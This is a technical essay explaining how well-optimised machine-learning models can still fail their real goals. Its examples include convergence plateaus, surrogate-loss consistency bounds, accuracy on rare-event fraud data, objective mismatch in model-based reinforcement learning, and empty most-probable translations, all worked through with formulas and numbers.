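# When an optimiser succeeds and the system fails: mismatch between the objective that is optimised and the outcome that matters

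## What does an optimiser's convergence prove?

Optimisation is the search for the settings that make a chosen number as large or as small as possible. In machine learning the settings are a model's parameters, often millions of numerical weights, and the number is usually a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded answers on a set of training examples. The optimiser is the program that runs this search. At each step it calculates which small change to the parameters would lower the loss, makes that change, and repeats. Engineers follow its progress on a loss curve, a plot of the loss against the number of steps, which typically drops steeply and then flattens. Once it is flat, they usually stop training and start using the model.

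A model may do its work badly even if nothing went wrong in the optimiser's search. The *objective* is the quantity that the optimiser is meant to maximise or minimise. The *goal* is the outcome that people want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A bank, for instance, may want to lose less money to fraud without blocking honest customers. Nobody can compute that during training, so the bank collects past transactions that its investigators labelled fraudulent or honest, and uses the labels as a proxy. The objective is further from the goal than the labels are, because it is an average penalty on the probabilities of fraud that the model predicts for those transactions.

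The *optimum* is the best value of the objective that any permitted parameter setting can reach, and *convergence* is the state in which further optimisation no longer changes the objective much. Neither definition refers to the goal. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* similarly describes convergence as loss values that hardly change from one step to the next, but adds that a model has converged when more training won't improve it, which is true only if "improve" means "lower the loss".

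### What a flat curve shows

A flat curve shows only that a particular optimiser has stopped improving a particular objective, and the optimiser may not have found the optimum. The loss of a large neural network sometimes stays level for a long time before falling again, and Google warns that this can give a "false sense of convergence".

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, produced this effect with a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of today's language models. The task was to read 16 random numbers, copy out the first, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The loss stayed poor for a long time, then dropped abruptly to its best value. On the plateau, the network already copied the first number correctly, but it got most of the sums wrong and tended to repeat the same output. Between about steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely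 fell, the network's attention weights (which set how much each input counts towards each output) shifted steadily towards the pairs needed for the sums. Artificially strengthening the weights at those positions shortened the plateau, and weakening them lengthened it.

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten textbook algorithms. For six of them, the loss on fresh examples improved slowly or not at all over a wide range of computing budgets, then dropped rapidly. In binary addition, the researchers could read some of the carry digits from the network's internal state before this rapid drop. Erasing those digits from a network that had mastered 16-bit addition raised its loss from under a billionth to 0.03, while a random erasure had almost no effect.

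Both experiments used puzzles with a known perfect answer, so the researchers knew a lower loss existed. Engineers training a bank's fraud model do not know whether a lower loss exists, so they cannot tell a plateau from an optimum.

Mathematics can sometimes settle the matter. An optimiser stalls where the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, is close to zero. As Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, point out, reaching such a place does not by itself limit the distance to the lowest possible loss. It takes an extra condition, for example the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

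$$\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2c\,\big(L(\theta)-L^*\big)$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the training loss at parameters $\theta$, $L^*$ is the lowest value it can take, and $c$ is a positive constant. Dividing by $2c$ shows that the loss exceeds its minimum by at most $\|\nabla L\|^2/2c$, so under this condition a vanishing gradient does prove that the loss is near its minimum. Theorists have established the inequality for very wide networks, under assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Simpler models often don't need it because their loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, use the fact that a convex loss has a single minimum, so the optimiser has no other minimum to get stuck in.

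### Four sources of failure

If a system's loss curve has flattened but its users are still unhappy, it helps to know which of four problems is the cause, because each needs a different fix.

1. The optimiser never reached the optimum. More steps or a better optimiser may cure this.
2. The model class or the data were too limited. A straight line cannot follow a curve, however well someone fits it, and a model fitted to a handful of examples picks up their accidents.
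3. The objective differs from the goal, so that a better value of the one need not bring more of the other.
4. The system turns a good score into a bad decision.

Bad decisions from good scores are easy to overlook because the model itself may be faultless. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, divides classification into a statistical problem, such as estimating the chance of rain, and a decision problem, such as whether to take an umbrella. Training addresses the statistical problem, but a person or a software default must set the *cut-off* for the decision, which is the probability at or above which a case counts as positive.

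For a shortfall on the objective itself, learning theory has a standard bookkeeping, which Bottou and Bousquet extended to cover imperfect optimisation. Let $L(f)$ now be the average loss of a model $f$ over all the cases it could meet, and not just the training examples. Let $f^*$ be the best function of any kind, $f_F$ the best one in the chosen model class, $f_n$ the one in that class with the lowest loss on the $n$ training examples, and $\hat f$ the one that the optimiser actually returned. Then

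$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{L(f_n)-L(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(f_F)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

Optimisation error corresponds to an optimum that the optimiser missed. Estimation error comes from limited data and approximation error from a limited model class.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) builds an argument on this sum. It calls the common belief that training yields a model which optimises its stated objective the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Formally, the assumption is that $\hat f$ minimises $L$ over all possible functions. It would hold given a model class that contains every function, training data that match the world exactly, and unlimited computation. In practice, models are finite, datasets are finite and often biased, and engineers stop training early, sometimes on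 purpose. All three errors are therefore present, and the trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective, however carefully someone wrote it. The paper treats limited data as a distinct problem because they change the objective that the optimiser works on. For example, a vision model that has seen insects only among leaves may learn to treat the leaves as a sign of an insect.

Maier and colleagues treat misspecification separately from the errors above. Even a perfect optimum of the stated objective would fall short of the goal, because human preferences are vague and depend on context, and no formula captures them fully. A bound on those errors therefore does not bound the shortfall, which could be of any size.

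The argument is sound in outline but proves less than it may seem to. Exact optimality over all functions is a very strict standard, and a model that misses it by one part in a million fails it just as a very poor model does. The algebra also contains a slip. Maier and colleagues mark all three errors as nonnegative, but optimisation error can be negative when measured on all future cases, because a model that stops short of the lowest training loss sometimes does better on new data. (Jiao and colleagues measure it on the training data, where it cannot be negative.) The conclusion still holds, because no member of a model class can do better than the best member, so any approximation error keeps the total above zero. Maier and colleagues also call for a principled limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. That recommendation needs further premises about strong optimisation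 and how capable agents behave, which do not follow from the three error terms.

Rare-event classification is often the opposite case. Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem small-scale when it is limited by the number of examples rather than by computing time, and in such problems an engineer can make the optimisation error negligible. With a convex loss, a few parameters and plenty of data, the trained model meets its stated objective for practical purposes, so the optimiser is not the cause if the model still fails.

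### Ten thousand cases, one hundred positives

Suppose the bank screens 10,000 transactions and 100 of them are fraudulent. Fraud is the positive class, and its share of all cases, the *base rate*, is 1%. Suppose also that 500 of the transactions carry a warning sign, such as a device the customer has never used before. Eighty of these are fraudulent, and the other 20 frauds are among the remaining 9,500 transactions.

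Any rule that labels transactions "fraud" or "no fraud" sorts them into true positives (frauds it flags), false positives (honest transactions it flags), false negatives (frauds it misses) and true negatives (honest transactions it lets through). The usual measures all come from these four counts. The table compares a rule that flags nothing with one that flags every transaction that has the warning sign.

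| | How to compute it | Always "no" | Flag the warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | count | 0 | 80 |
| False positives (FP) | count | 0 | 420 |
| False negatives (FN) | count | 100 | 20 |
| True negatives (TN) | count | 9,900 | 9,480 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99% | 95.6% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined (0/0) | 16% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
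| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0 by convention | 0.27 |

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that really are positive, and *recall* is the share of real positives that the rule flags. *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two.

The rule that catches no fraud is more accurate by more than three percentage points. Google's machine-learning course, which uses the same 1% base rate, calls such a model useless. Its accuracy rises as positives become rarer. A tutorial for Google's TensorFlow software library, *Classification on imbalanced data*, uses real card data with 492 frauds in 284,807 transactions, where always answering "no" would be 99.83% accurate. The same problem arises in astronomy, where *Active Learning for Planet Habitability Classification under Extreme Class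 Imbalance* (2026) makes recall the main measure and rejects accuracy on its own, because calling every planet uninhabitable would be so accurate.

A perfectly trained model can amount to the "always no" rule, even though nobody would build that rule deliberately. One example is a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, with the warning sign as its only input. It is trained on log loss, which is the average, over all cases, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means, according to TensorFlow, that predicting the true probability is optimal. The best predictions are therefore 16% for transactions with the sign (80 out of 500) and about 0.2% for those without it (20 out of 9,500).

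If the model starts by giving every transaction a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Giving every transaction the base rate of 1% lowers the loss to 0.056. Learning what the warning sign means lowers it to 0.036, where it stays. So about 97% of the fall in loss comes from learning that fraud is rare. In *Initialize bias using class probabilities*, a PyTorch forum user quotes a similar remark by Andrej Karpathy about imbalanced data, that in its first few iterations the network is "basically just learning the bias", the constant term that encodes the base rate.

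This time the flat curve does show that the optimiser has reached the minimum. The loss is convex, and the model can represent both probabilities exactly. If the 10,000 transactions are the whole population, all three error terms are zero and the Objective Satisfaction Assumption holds exactly. No model could use the warning sign to reach a lower loss. But the usual default cut-off is one half, and the highest probability the model gives is 0.16, so it outputs "no" for all 10,000 transactions. With a cut-off of 0.1, the same model would produce the results in the right-hand column of the table.

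Some measures use the scores and ignore the cut-off. The most common is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, while random scores or the same score for everybody give 0.5. The trained model has an AUROC of 0.88, so it ranks people fairly well even though it identifies none of the positives at its cut-off.

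*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, about 80% of the cases to which a well-calibrated model gives a probability near 0.8 are positive. The trained fraud model is perfectly calibrated, but so is a model that gives every transaction a 1% probability of fraud and therefore doesn't distinguish between any of them.

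Writers on rare events disagree about how far to trust AUROC. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that earlier studies found accuracy and F1 misleading under strong imbalance and AUROC often more stable. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested classifiers on credit-card data and found AUROC comparatively high, while the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, averaged only 0.523. The two findings are compatible. AUROC compares positives with negatives regardless of how many there are of each, so it doesn't change with the base rate and doesn't show when false alarms far outnumber real cases. If frauds were as common as honest transactions, and the warning sign still appeared in the same share of each, flagging it would have a precision of 95% instead of 16%,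 but the AUROC would still be 0.88.

An optimiser that has done everything asked of it can therefore leave a gap between objective and goal at any of these points:

1. between the training loss and the decision, because the loss grades probabilities and the bank needs correct answers;
2. between the scores and the cut-off that someone applies to them;
3. between the label and the outcome it stands for, as when investigators never hear of a fraud and the records list it as honest;
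4. between a proxy and the goal once selection becomes strong, where Goodhart's law applies: a measure tends to become less informative about the goal once people use it as a target.

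## Does a lower training loss mean better decisions?

Even when a bank wants few wrong answers from its fraud model, engineers rarely train the model to minimise the number of wrong answers directly, though in principle they could. They minimise log loss or something similar, then count the mistakes afterwards. A well-known theorem supports this practice, but it assumes that the model can represent any function, and the models people train are usually more limited.

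### Why training avoids the error rate

Suppose each case $x$ has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and the model gives it a score $f(x)$. The model answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The product of label and score, $v = y f(x)$, is the *margin*, which is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The *zero-one loss* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

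This loss is a step function of the margin. A small change in the parameters moves every score a little, but usually no score crosses zero, so the error rate does not change. Its gradient is then zero, which gives a gradient-based optimiser no direction to move in. Better search methods do not solve the problem in general. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, points out that minimising the error rate on a training set is typically NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

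A *surrogate loss* replaces the step with a curve $\varphi(v)$ that slopes downwards at $v=0$. Most common surrogates are convex, including log loss, which becomes the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-v})$ when written in terms of the margin $v$.

Training on a surrogate loss has another advantage besides speed. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note that a low average surrogate loss on the training examples can guarantee something about new cases even when the class of models is so rich that a low error rate on those examples does not.

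### The classical guarantee

Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of $f$ over all the cases it could meet, and $R_\varphi(f)$ its average surrogate loss over the same cases. Let $R^*$ and $R_\varphi^*$ be the lowest values that any function could reach. (Strictly, any measurable function, a condition that excludes only mathematical oddities.) Bartlett and colleagues proved that

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\;\le\;R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*$$

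where $\psi$ is a function that depends only on the choice of surrogate. For a suitable surrogate, $\psi$ is zero at zero and positive everywhere else. If training then pushes the right-hand side to zero, the excess error on the left has to go to zero as well.

The suitable surrogates are the *classification-calibrated* ones. The name is unfortunate, because this property has little to do with the calibration of probabilities. It means that, for any single case, the score with the lowest expected loss has the right sign. To see when this holds, let $\eta$ be the chance that a case with features $x$ is positive. If the model gives it the score $\alpha$, the expected surrogate loss is

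$$\eta\,\varphi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha)$$

and the slope of this expression at $\alpha=0$ is $(2\eta-1)\,\varphi'(0)$. If $\varphi'(0)$ is negative and the case is more likely positive than not, the slope is negative, so the loss falls as the score rises above zero. The best score is therefore positive. If the case is more likely negative, the best score is negative. Since $f$ may be any function, it can take the best score at every $x$ separately, and its answers are then the best possible ones everywhere.

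Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex surrogate is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a derivative at zero and that derivative is negative. A loss equal to $e^{-2v}$ for negative margins and $e^{-v}$ for positive ones is strictly convex and always decreasing, but it fails this condition because it has a kink at zero. The score that minimises its expected loss is exactly 0 both for a case with a 40% chance of being positive and for a case with a 60% chance, so even a perfectly trained model's scores would not distinguish the two.

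The guarantee also bounds the excess classification error in terms of the excess surrogate loss, $\varepsilon = R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*$. The table lists the bounds that follow from Zhang's constants.

| Surrogate | $\varphi(v)$ | Excess error is at most | If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-v)$ | $\varepsilon$ | 1 percentage point |
| Squared | $(1-v)^2$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 10 points |
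| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-v})$ | $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ | 14 points |
| Exponential | $e^{-v}$ | $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ | 14 points |

Under log loss, the bound on excess error scales with the square root of the excess loss, so halving the bound requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that a square-root rate near zero holds for essentially all the smooth losses in common use. These are worst-case bounds, though, and Bartlett and colleagues derive tighter ones for problems in which few cases have a probability close to one half.

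The hinge loss looks best in this table, but it has a serious drawback for a bank. Zhang shows that its ideal score is +1 for every case that is more likely positive than not and −1 for every case that is less likely. A transaction with a 2% chance of fraud and one with a 45% chance ideally get the same score, so the bank can't sensibly move the cut-off later. The hinge loss also has a corner, which slows gradient methods down. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, remove the corner with a loss that is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and bends smoothly outside that range. They prove that it keeps the hinge loss's one-for-one rate. On a standard set of small photographs with deliberately corrupted labels, their loss beat the usual log loss by 2.6%.

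All this concerns the error rate, which may itself be a poor measure of the goal. The fraud model that answers "no" to all 10,000 transactions satisfies the theorem. Its log loss is as low as possible, and so is its error rate, because "no" is the more likely answer for every transaction.

### A straight line that learns the wrong sign

The theorem assumes that the score $f(x)$ can be set separately for each $x$. A model with fewer parameters than there are distinct cases has to compromise between cases, which can lead to very poor decisions.

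Suppose a simple model has one parameter, $w$, scores each case as $wx$, and predicts the sign of the score. In 90% of cases, $x=1$ and the label is +1. In the other 10%, $x=20$ and the label is −1. Because $x$ is always positive, the model predicts +1 for every case if $w$ is positive, which is wrong in 10% of cases, and −1 for every case if $w$ is negative, which is wrong in 90%.

With squared loss, the average over all cases is

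$$0.9\,(1-w)^2+0.1\,(1+20w)^2 \;=\; 1+2.2\,w+40.9\,w^2$$

This is a parabola with a unique minimum at $w=-2.2/81.8\approx-0.027$, where the average loss is 0.970. An optimiser that works perfectly finds this negative $w$, and the trained model is wrong nine times out of ten. A model with $w=0.01$ would be right nine times out of ten, but its average loss is higher, at 1.026.

Perhaps squared loss is to blame, since it penalises large scores even when their sign is right. Hinge and logistic loss don't have that fault. They choose a negative $w$ all the same:

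| Surrogate | Best $w$ | Average loss there | Average loss at $w=0$ | Error rate at the best $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | −0.027 | 0.970 | 1 | 90% |
| Hinge | −0.050 | 0.945 | 1 | 90% |
| Logistic | −0.060 | 0.678 | 0.693 | 90% |

The average hinge loss is lowest at $w=-0.05$. For $w$ between −0.05 and 1, it is $0.9(1-w)+0.1(1+20w)=1+1.1w$, which falls as $w$ decreases. At −0.05 the loss on the cases with $x=20$ reaches zero. Below −0.05 it stays at zero, while the loss on the other 90% keeps rising as $w$ decreases.

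No other convex, classification-calibrated loss would do better. The slope of the average loss at $w=0$ is

$$0.9\cdot 1\cdot\varphi'(0)\;-\;0.1\cdot 20\cdot\varphi'(0)\;=\;-1.1\,\varphi'(0)$$

which is positive whenever $\varphi'(0)$ is negative. A convex curve that is rising at zero has its lower values to the left of zero, so the best $w$ is negative for every such loss. Comparing this with the slope in the proof shows what has gone wrong. With an unrestricted $f$, the sign of the best score at $x$ depends on how likely a positive label is at that $x$. With $w$ times $x$ there is only one sign to choose, and it depends on the average of label times input, in which a case with $x=20$ counts twenty times as much as a case with $x=1$. If the rarer cases sat at $x=8$ instead of 20, the average would be positive, and all three losses would choose the right sign.

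The assumption about the class of functions is therefore the one that fails. The surrogates are fine, the optimiser has found the exact minimum, and more data would change nothing. An unrestricted function could give +1 at $x=1$ and −1 at $x=20$, with no errors and zero squared loss. Adding one parameter, a constant term, would be enough, because the score $1.105-0.105x$ passes through both points (up to rounding).

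Many models in the class err on only 10% of cases, but training does not select them because they have a higher loss. The small size of the class therefore does not fully explain the 90% error rate.

### Guarantees for a restricted class

Theorists have since tried to say what a low surrogate loss is worth when the class of models, call it $\mathcal H$, is not the class of all functions. The result is a family of inequalities called *$\mathcal H$-consistency bounds*. Mao and colleagues write them in this form, for every model $h$ in the class:

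$$R(h)-R^*(\mathcal H)+M_{01}(\mathcal H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R_\varphi(h)-R_\varphi^*(\mathcal H)+M_\varphi(\mathcal H)\big)$$

Here $R^*(\mathcal H)$ and $R_\varphi^*(\mathcal H)$ are the lowest error rate and the lowest surrogate loss within the class, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function such as $\Gamma(t)=t$ or $\Gamma(t)=\sqrt t$. The new ingredient is $M$, the *minimizability gap*. For the surrogate it is

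$$M_\varphi(\mathcal H)=R_\varphi^*(\mathcal H)-\mathbb E_x\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\,\text{expected surrogate loss of } h \text{ at } x\Big]$$

and $M_{01}$ is the same thing for the zero-one loss. The last term is the average loss one could reach by picking a different member of the class for each $x$. So $M$ is the price of having to use one model for all cases at once.

In the example with hinge loss, one could pick $w=1$ for the cases at $x=1$ and $w=-0.05$ for those at $x=20$, and the loss would be zero. The best single $w$ leaves a loss of 0.945, so $M_\varphi=0.945$. For the error rate, separate choices would make no mistakes and the best single choice errs on 10%, so $M_{01}=0.1$. With hinge loss $\Gamma(t)=t$. At the trained value of $w$ the difference $R_\varphi(h)-R_\varphi^*(\mathcal H)$ is zero, and the bound becomes

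$$R(h)-0.1+0.1\;\le\;0+0.945$$

A guarantee that the error rate is at most 94.5% is correct when the true rate is 90%, but it is too weak to be useful. Training has removed all it can from the bound, and almost all of the bound is left. Mao and colleagues make the general point that driving the surrogate's shortfall within the class to zero cannot guarantee that the error rate's shortfall also goes to zero, and they mention linear models as a well-known case. Zhang had given a similar warning in 2004, with a bound that includes a separate term for the smallest excess surrogate loss that the class allows.

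The gap is zero if $\mathcal H$ contains every function, and the classical guarantee then holds again. It is also zero if some model in the class predicts perfectly, a case that Mao and colleagues consider particularly relevant to complex neural networks. Their view has some merit, because a large network can adapt its scores to very different inputs, which $w$ times $x$ cannot do. But a network that fits its training examples perfectly may not predict perfectly on all future cases, and the bound covers all cases. In the fraud example the gap is zero because the model has only two kinds of transaction to deal with and can set a probability for each.

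Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derives such bounds for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. Zhong also cites experiments by Long and Servedio (2013) showing that a loss without the classical guarantee can do much better than one that has it, if the first loss suits the class of models in use. A guarantee that covers all functions may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a loss for a model class that contains only some of them.

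The choice of surrogate sometimes decides the outcome. Zhang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 999 times in 1,000, with only two models to choose from, one that gives heads a probability of 100% and another that gives it 10%. The first model wrongly predicts the next toss 0.1% of the time, while the second always predicts tails and is wrong 99.9% of the time. But log loss is infinite when an event occurs that a model gave zero probability, so a single tail in the data is enough to make the second model score better. Under squared loss on the probabilities, the first model scores better, by 0.001 to 0.81. Both models are far too simple, so the choice between them depends on how heavily the loss function penalises different kinds of error, such as overconfidence.

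### A better forecast and a worse controller

In the cases so far, the model's answer has been nearly the same thing as the decision. In many systems, though, a separate program acts on the model's output, which further weakens the link between loss and outcome. The best-known demonstration is *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020), which gave the problem its name. The experiment is now dated, since it used simple networks and two standard simulated tasks, but it is still the clearest one on this point.

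Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible by acting in an environment. In the model-based kind, the agent also learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state $s'$ from the present state $s$ and the action $a$. A planner then tries out sequences of actions in the model and carries out the most promising one. There are two optimisations, one after the other:

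$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\qquad\text{and then}\qquad \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}}\ \mathbb E\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

The reward $r$ does not appear in the left-hand expression, so training gives equal weight to accuracy on every recorded transition, whether or not that transition matters for the task.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 dynamics models for *cartpole*, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and 2,400 for *half cheetah*, where a two-legged figure has to run. For each model they measured the likelihood of held-out transitions (higher likelihood means lower log loss) and the planner's average reward with it over ten trials. They did this with three sets of transitions, one from expert runs, one collected by the learning agent, and one spread over the whole range of states and actions. The correlations between likelihood and reward were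 as follows.

| Transitions used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The agent's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Spread over all states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Lambert and colleagues argue that the correlation would be perfect if the usual assumptions were fully valid. That standard is too strict, because reward in cartpole tops out at about 180. Once a model is good enough to reach that ceiling, further accuracy cannot raise the reward, so even a harmless relationship would have a correlation below 1. The low correlation for expert runs in half cheetah is also partly due to early trials in which the cheetah got into a position from which it could not recover. The widely spread transitions overlap little with the states the agent visits, so accuracy on them is unsurprisingly a weak guide to reward. But that lack of overlap is also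 the problem, because the loss is an average over one set of states and the task depends on others.

Two further experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, the group tested the planner at every stage of training cartpole models. With transitions spread over all states, the reward peaked well before the validation loss stopped improving. After 500 passes through the data, the loss was still falling slowly, but the reward had already dropped. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss would therefore have given a worse controller than one available earlier in the same run.

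In the other experiment, the researchers took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The plans made with the two models looked similar apart from one peak around the 25th step. This shows that models with similar loss can earn very different rewards. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model that performs this badly, because the researchers deliberately searched for one.

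A planner can do badly even with an accurate model. *Mismatched No More*, by Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, describes one way this can happen, in which the agent seeks out the few states where an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes. A planner looks for the highest predicted reward, even if that prediction is an overestimate. An agent with an inaccurate model can also do well if it acts in ways that never expose the model's errors.

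A theorem that researchers often cite in defence of likelihood training shows the same weakness. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote it in this form:

$$\big|J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\hat M}}\;+\;\frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}$$

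The left side is the difference between the total reward that the learned model $\hat M$ predicts for a way of acting $\pi$ and the total that $\pi$ earns in the real environment $M$. On the right, $\varepsilon_{\hat M}$ bounds the model's average error on the states in its data, $\varepsilon_\pi$ bounds how far $\pi$ departs from the behaviour that produced the data, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much the agent discounts later rewards.

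So a more accurate model tightens the guarantee, again at a square-root rate. But with $\gamma=0.99$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can never exceed 100, yet a model error of 0.0001 adds 140 to the bound. The second term is more troublesome in practice. The purpose of planning is to improve on the old behaviour, so $\varepsilon_\pi$ grows when planning succeeds.

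As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave transitions less weight in the loss the further they lay from the best path. This reduced the data needed for the cartpole task, but the method requires knowing the best path beforehand, in which case a planner is hardly needed. A simpler change was to measure the validation loss on whole stretches of a run instead of on shuffled single transitions. In the paper's appendix, this raised the loss's correlation with reward only slightly.

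Wei and colleagues later found 46 papers that proposed solutions and sorted them into four groups. The first corrects for the difference between the data and the states the agent will encounter. The second derives both model training and action choice from a single probability problem. The third, the largest, requires only that the model estimate future reward correctly, even if it is wrong about everything else. The fourth passes the reward signal back through the planner into the model, so the model is trained directly on how good the resulting decisions are.

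The survey also complicates the original finding. Some later studies found that performance improves less and less as accuracy rises, which a performance ceiling would explain as well as a mismatch would. In Bayesian theory, learning from single transitions is optimal if the agent tracks all its uncertainty and plans accordingly, but this generally requires too much computation. Wei and colleagues still called the issue a substantial research gap, and they note that it affects engineering outside the laboratory. In automated vehicles, one team typically builds the module that forecasts how others will move, and another builds the controller. The combined system can fail even when each module passes its own tests.

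### When the most probable answer is no answer

Machine translation in the 2010s gives an even clearer example of the difference between a good model and a good decision. A neural translation model gives a probability to each possible next word, given the source sentence and the words so far. It is trained to minimise log loss on human translations. The probability of a complete sentence is the product of its word probabilities, and the natural decision is to output the most probable sentence. Systems at the time could not search through all sentences, so they used *beam search*, which keeps only a few promising beginnings at each step. Keeping more beginnings did not reliably help, and Koehn and Knowles (2017) found in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* that translations got worse when too many were kept.

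In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the most probable output of a standard translation model for every sentence in an English–German test set. Each added word multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so the search could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output contained no words. Beam search usually missed the most probable output, even when it kept 100 partial translations at a time, and its translations were good because of these misses.

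A model doesn't have to be bad to rank an empty translation first. The researchers did find a bias towards short outputs, and the empty translations disappeared when they imposed a minimum length. But suppose that one in a thousand translations in the training data is missing by accident, and that a model learns the data perfectly, so it gives the empty sentence a probability of 0.001. Suppose also that a good translation has 20 words, each with a probability of 0.7, because there are usually other ways to phrase things. The probability of that translation is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008. The empty sentence is more probable, even though 999 out of 1,000 outputs drawn at random from the model would contain a translation. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) make this argument in general form in *MAP's not dead yet*. They also ran exact searches on LLaMA-7B, a much larger language model, and still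 found degenerate outputs among the most probable ones.

The fault in the toy example lies in the decision rule. Choosing the most probable sentence is the best policy if all that counts is matching the reference word for word. This is the zero-one loss again, applied to whole sentences, and it gives a translation with one unusual synonym the same score as a blank page.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found that translation models reproduced many statistics of the training data well, but that the single most probable output had so little probability that it was close to arbitrary. They recommended *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, an older method that samples several translations from the model, compares each with the others, and outputs the one most similar to the rest on average. This method avoids choosing an empty translation, which resembles almost nothing else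 in the sample. Freitag and colleagues (2022), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, used a learned measure of translation quality for the comparison. Human judges rated the results significantly better than the beam search translations, although the model had given the beam search translations a much higher probability.

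## Why does a well-trained classifier miss most rare cases?

Rare-event classifiers resemble the translation model whose most probable output was blank, because the most probable answer for nearly every transaction is "not fraud". The fraud model with a single warning sign caught no fraud at a cut-off of one half. A model with a finely graded score catches more cases, though often only a few more, and a short calculation gives the exact number.

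### How rarity moves the boundary

Suppose every transaction has a suspicion score $x$. Among honest transactions, $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among frauds, $x$ is normally distributed with mean $D$ and standard deviation 1, so $D$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. There are $r$ honest transactions for each fraud.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transaction with score $x$ is fraudulent are the odds before anyone sees the score, $1/r$, times the ratio of the two densities at $x$:

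$$\text{odds}(x)=\frac1r\cdot\frac{e^{-(x-D)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}}=\frac1r\,e^{Dx-D^2/2}$$

To be right as often as possible, a rule has to give the more probable answer for each transaction, so it flags those whose odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$x>\frac D2+\frac{\ln r}{D}$$

If the two groups are equally large, $\ln r$ is zero and the boundary lies halfway between the two means. As $r$ grows, the boundary moves towards the frauds and eventually past most of them. The share of frauds that still lie above it is

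$$\text{recall}=\Phi\!\left(\frac D2-\frac{\ln r}{D}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $D=2$ the results are as follows.

| Honest transactions per fraud | Boundary | Recall | Precision | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 15.9% |
| 9 | 2.10 | 46% | 74% | 7.0% |
| 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 67% | 0.95% |
| 999 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 63% | 0.10% |

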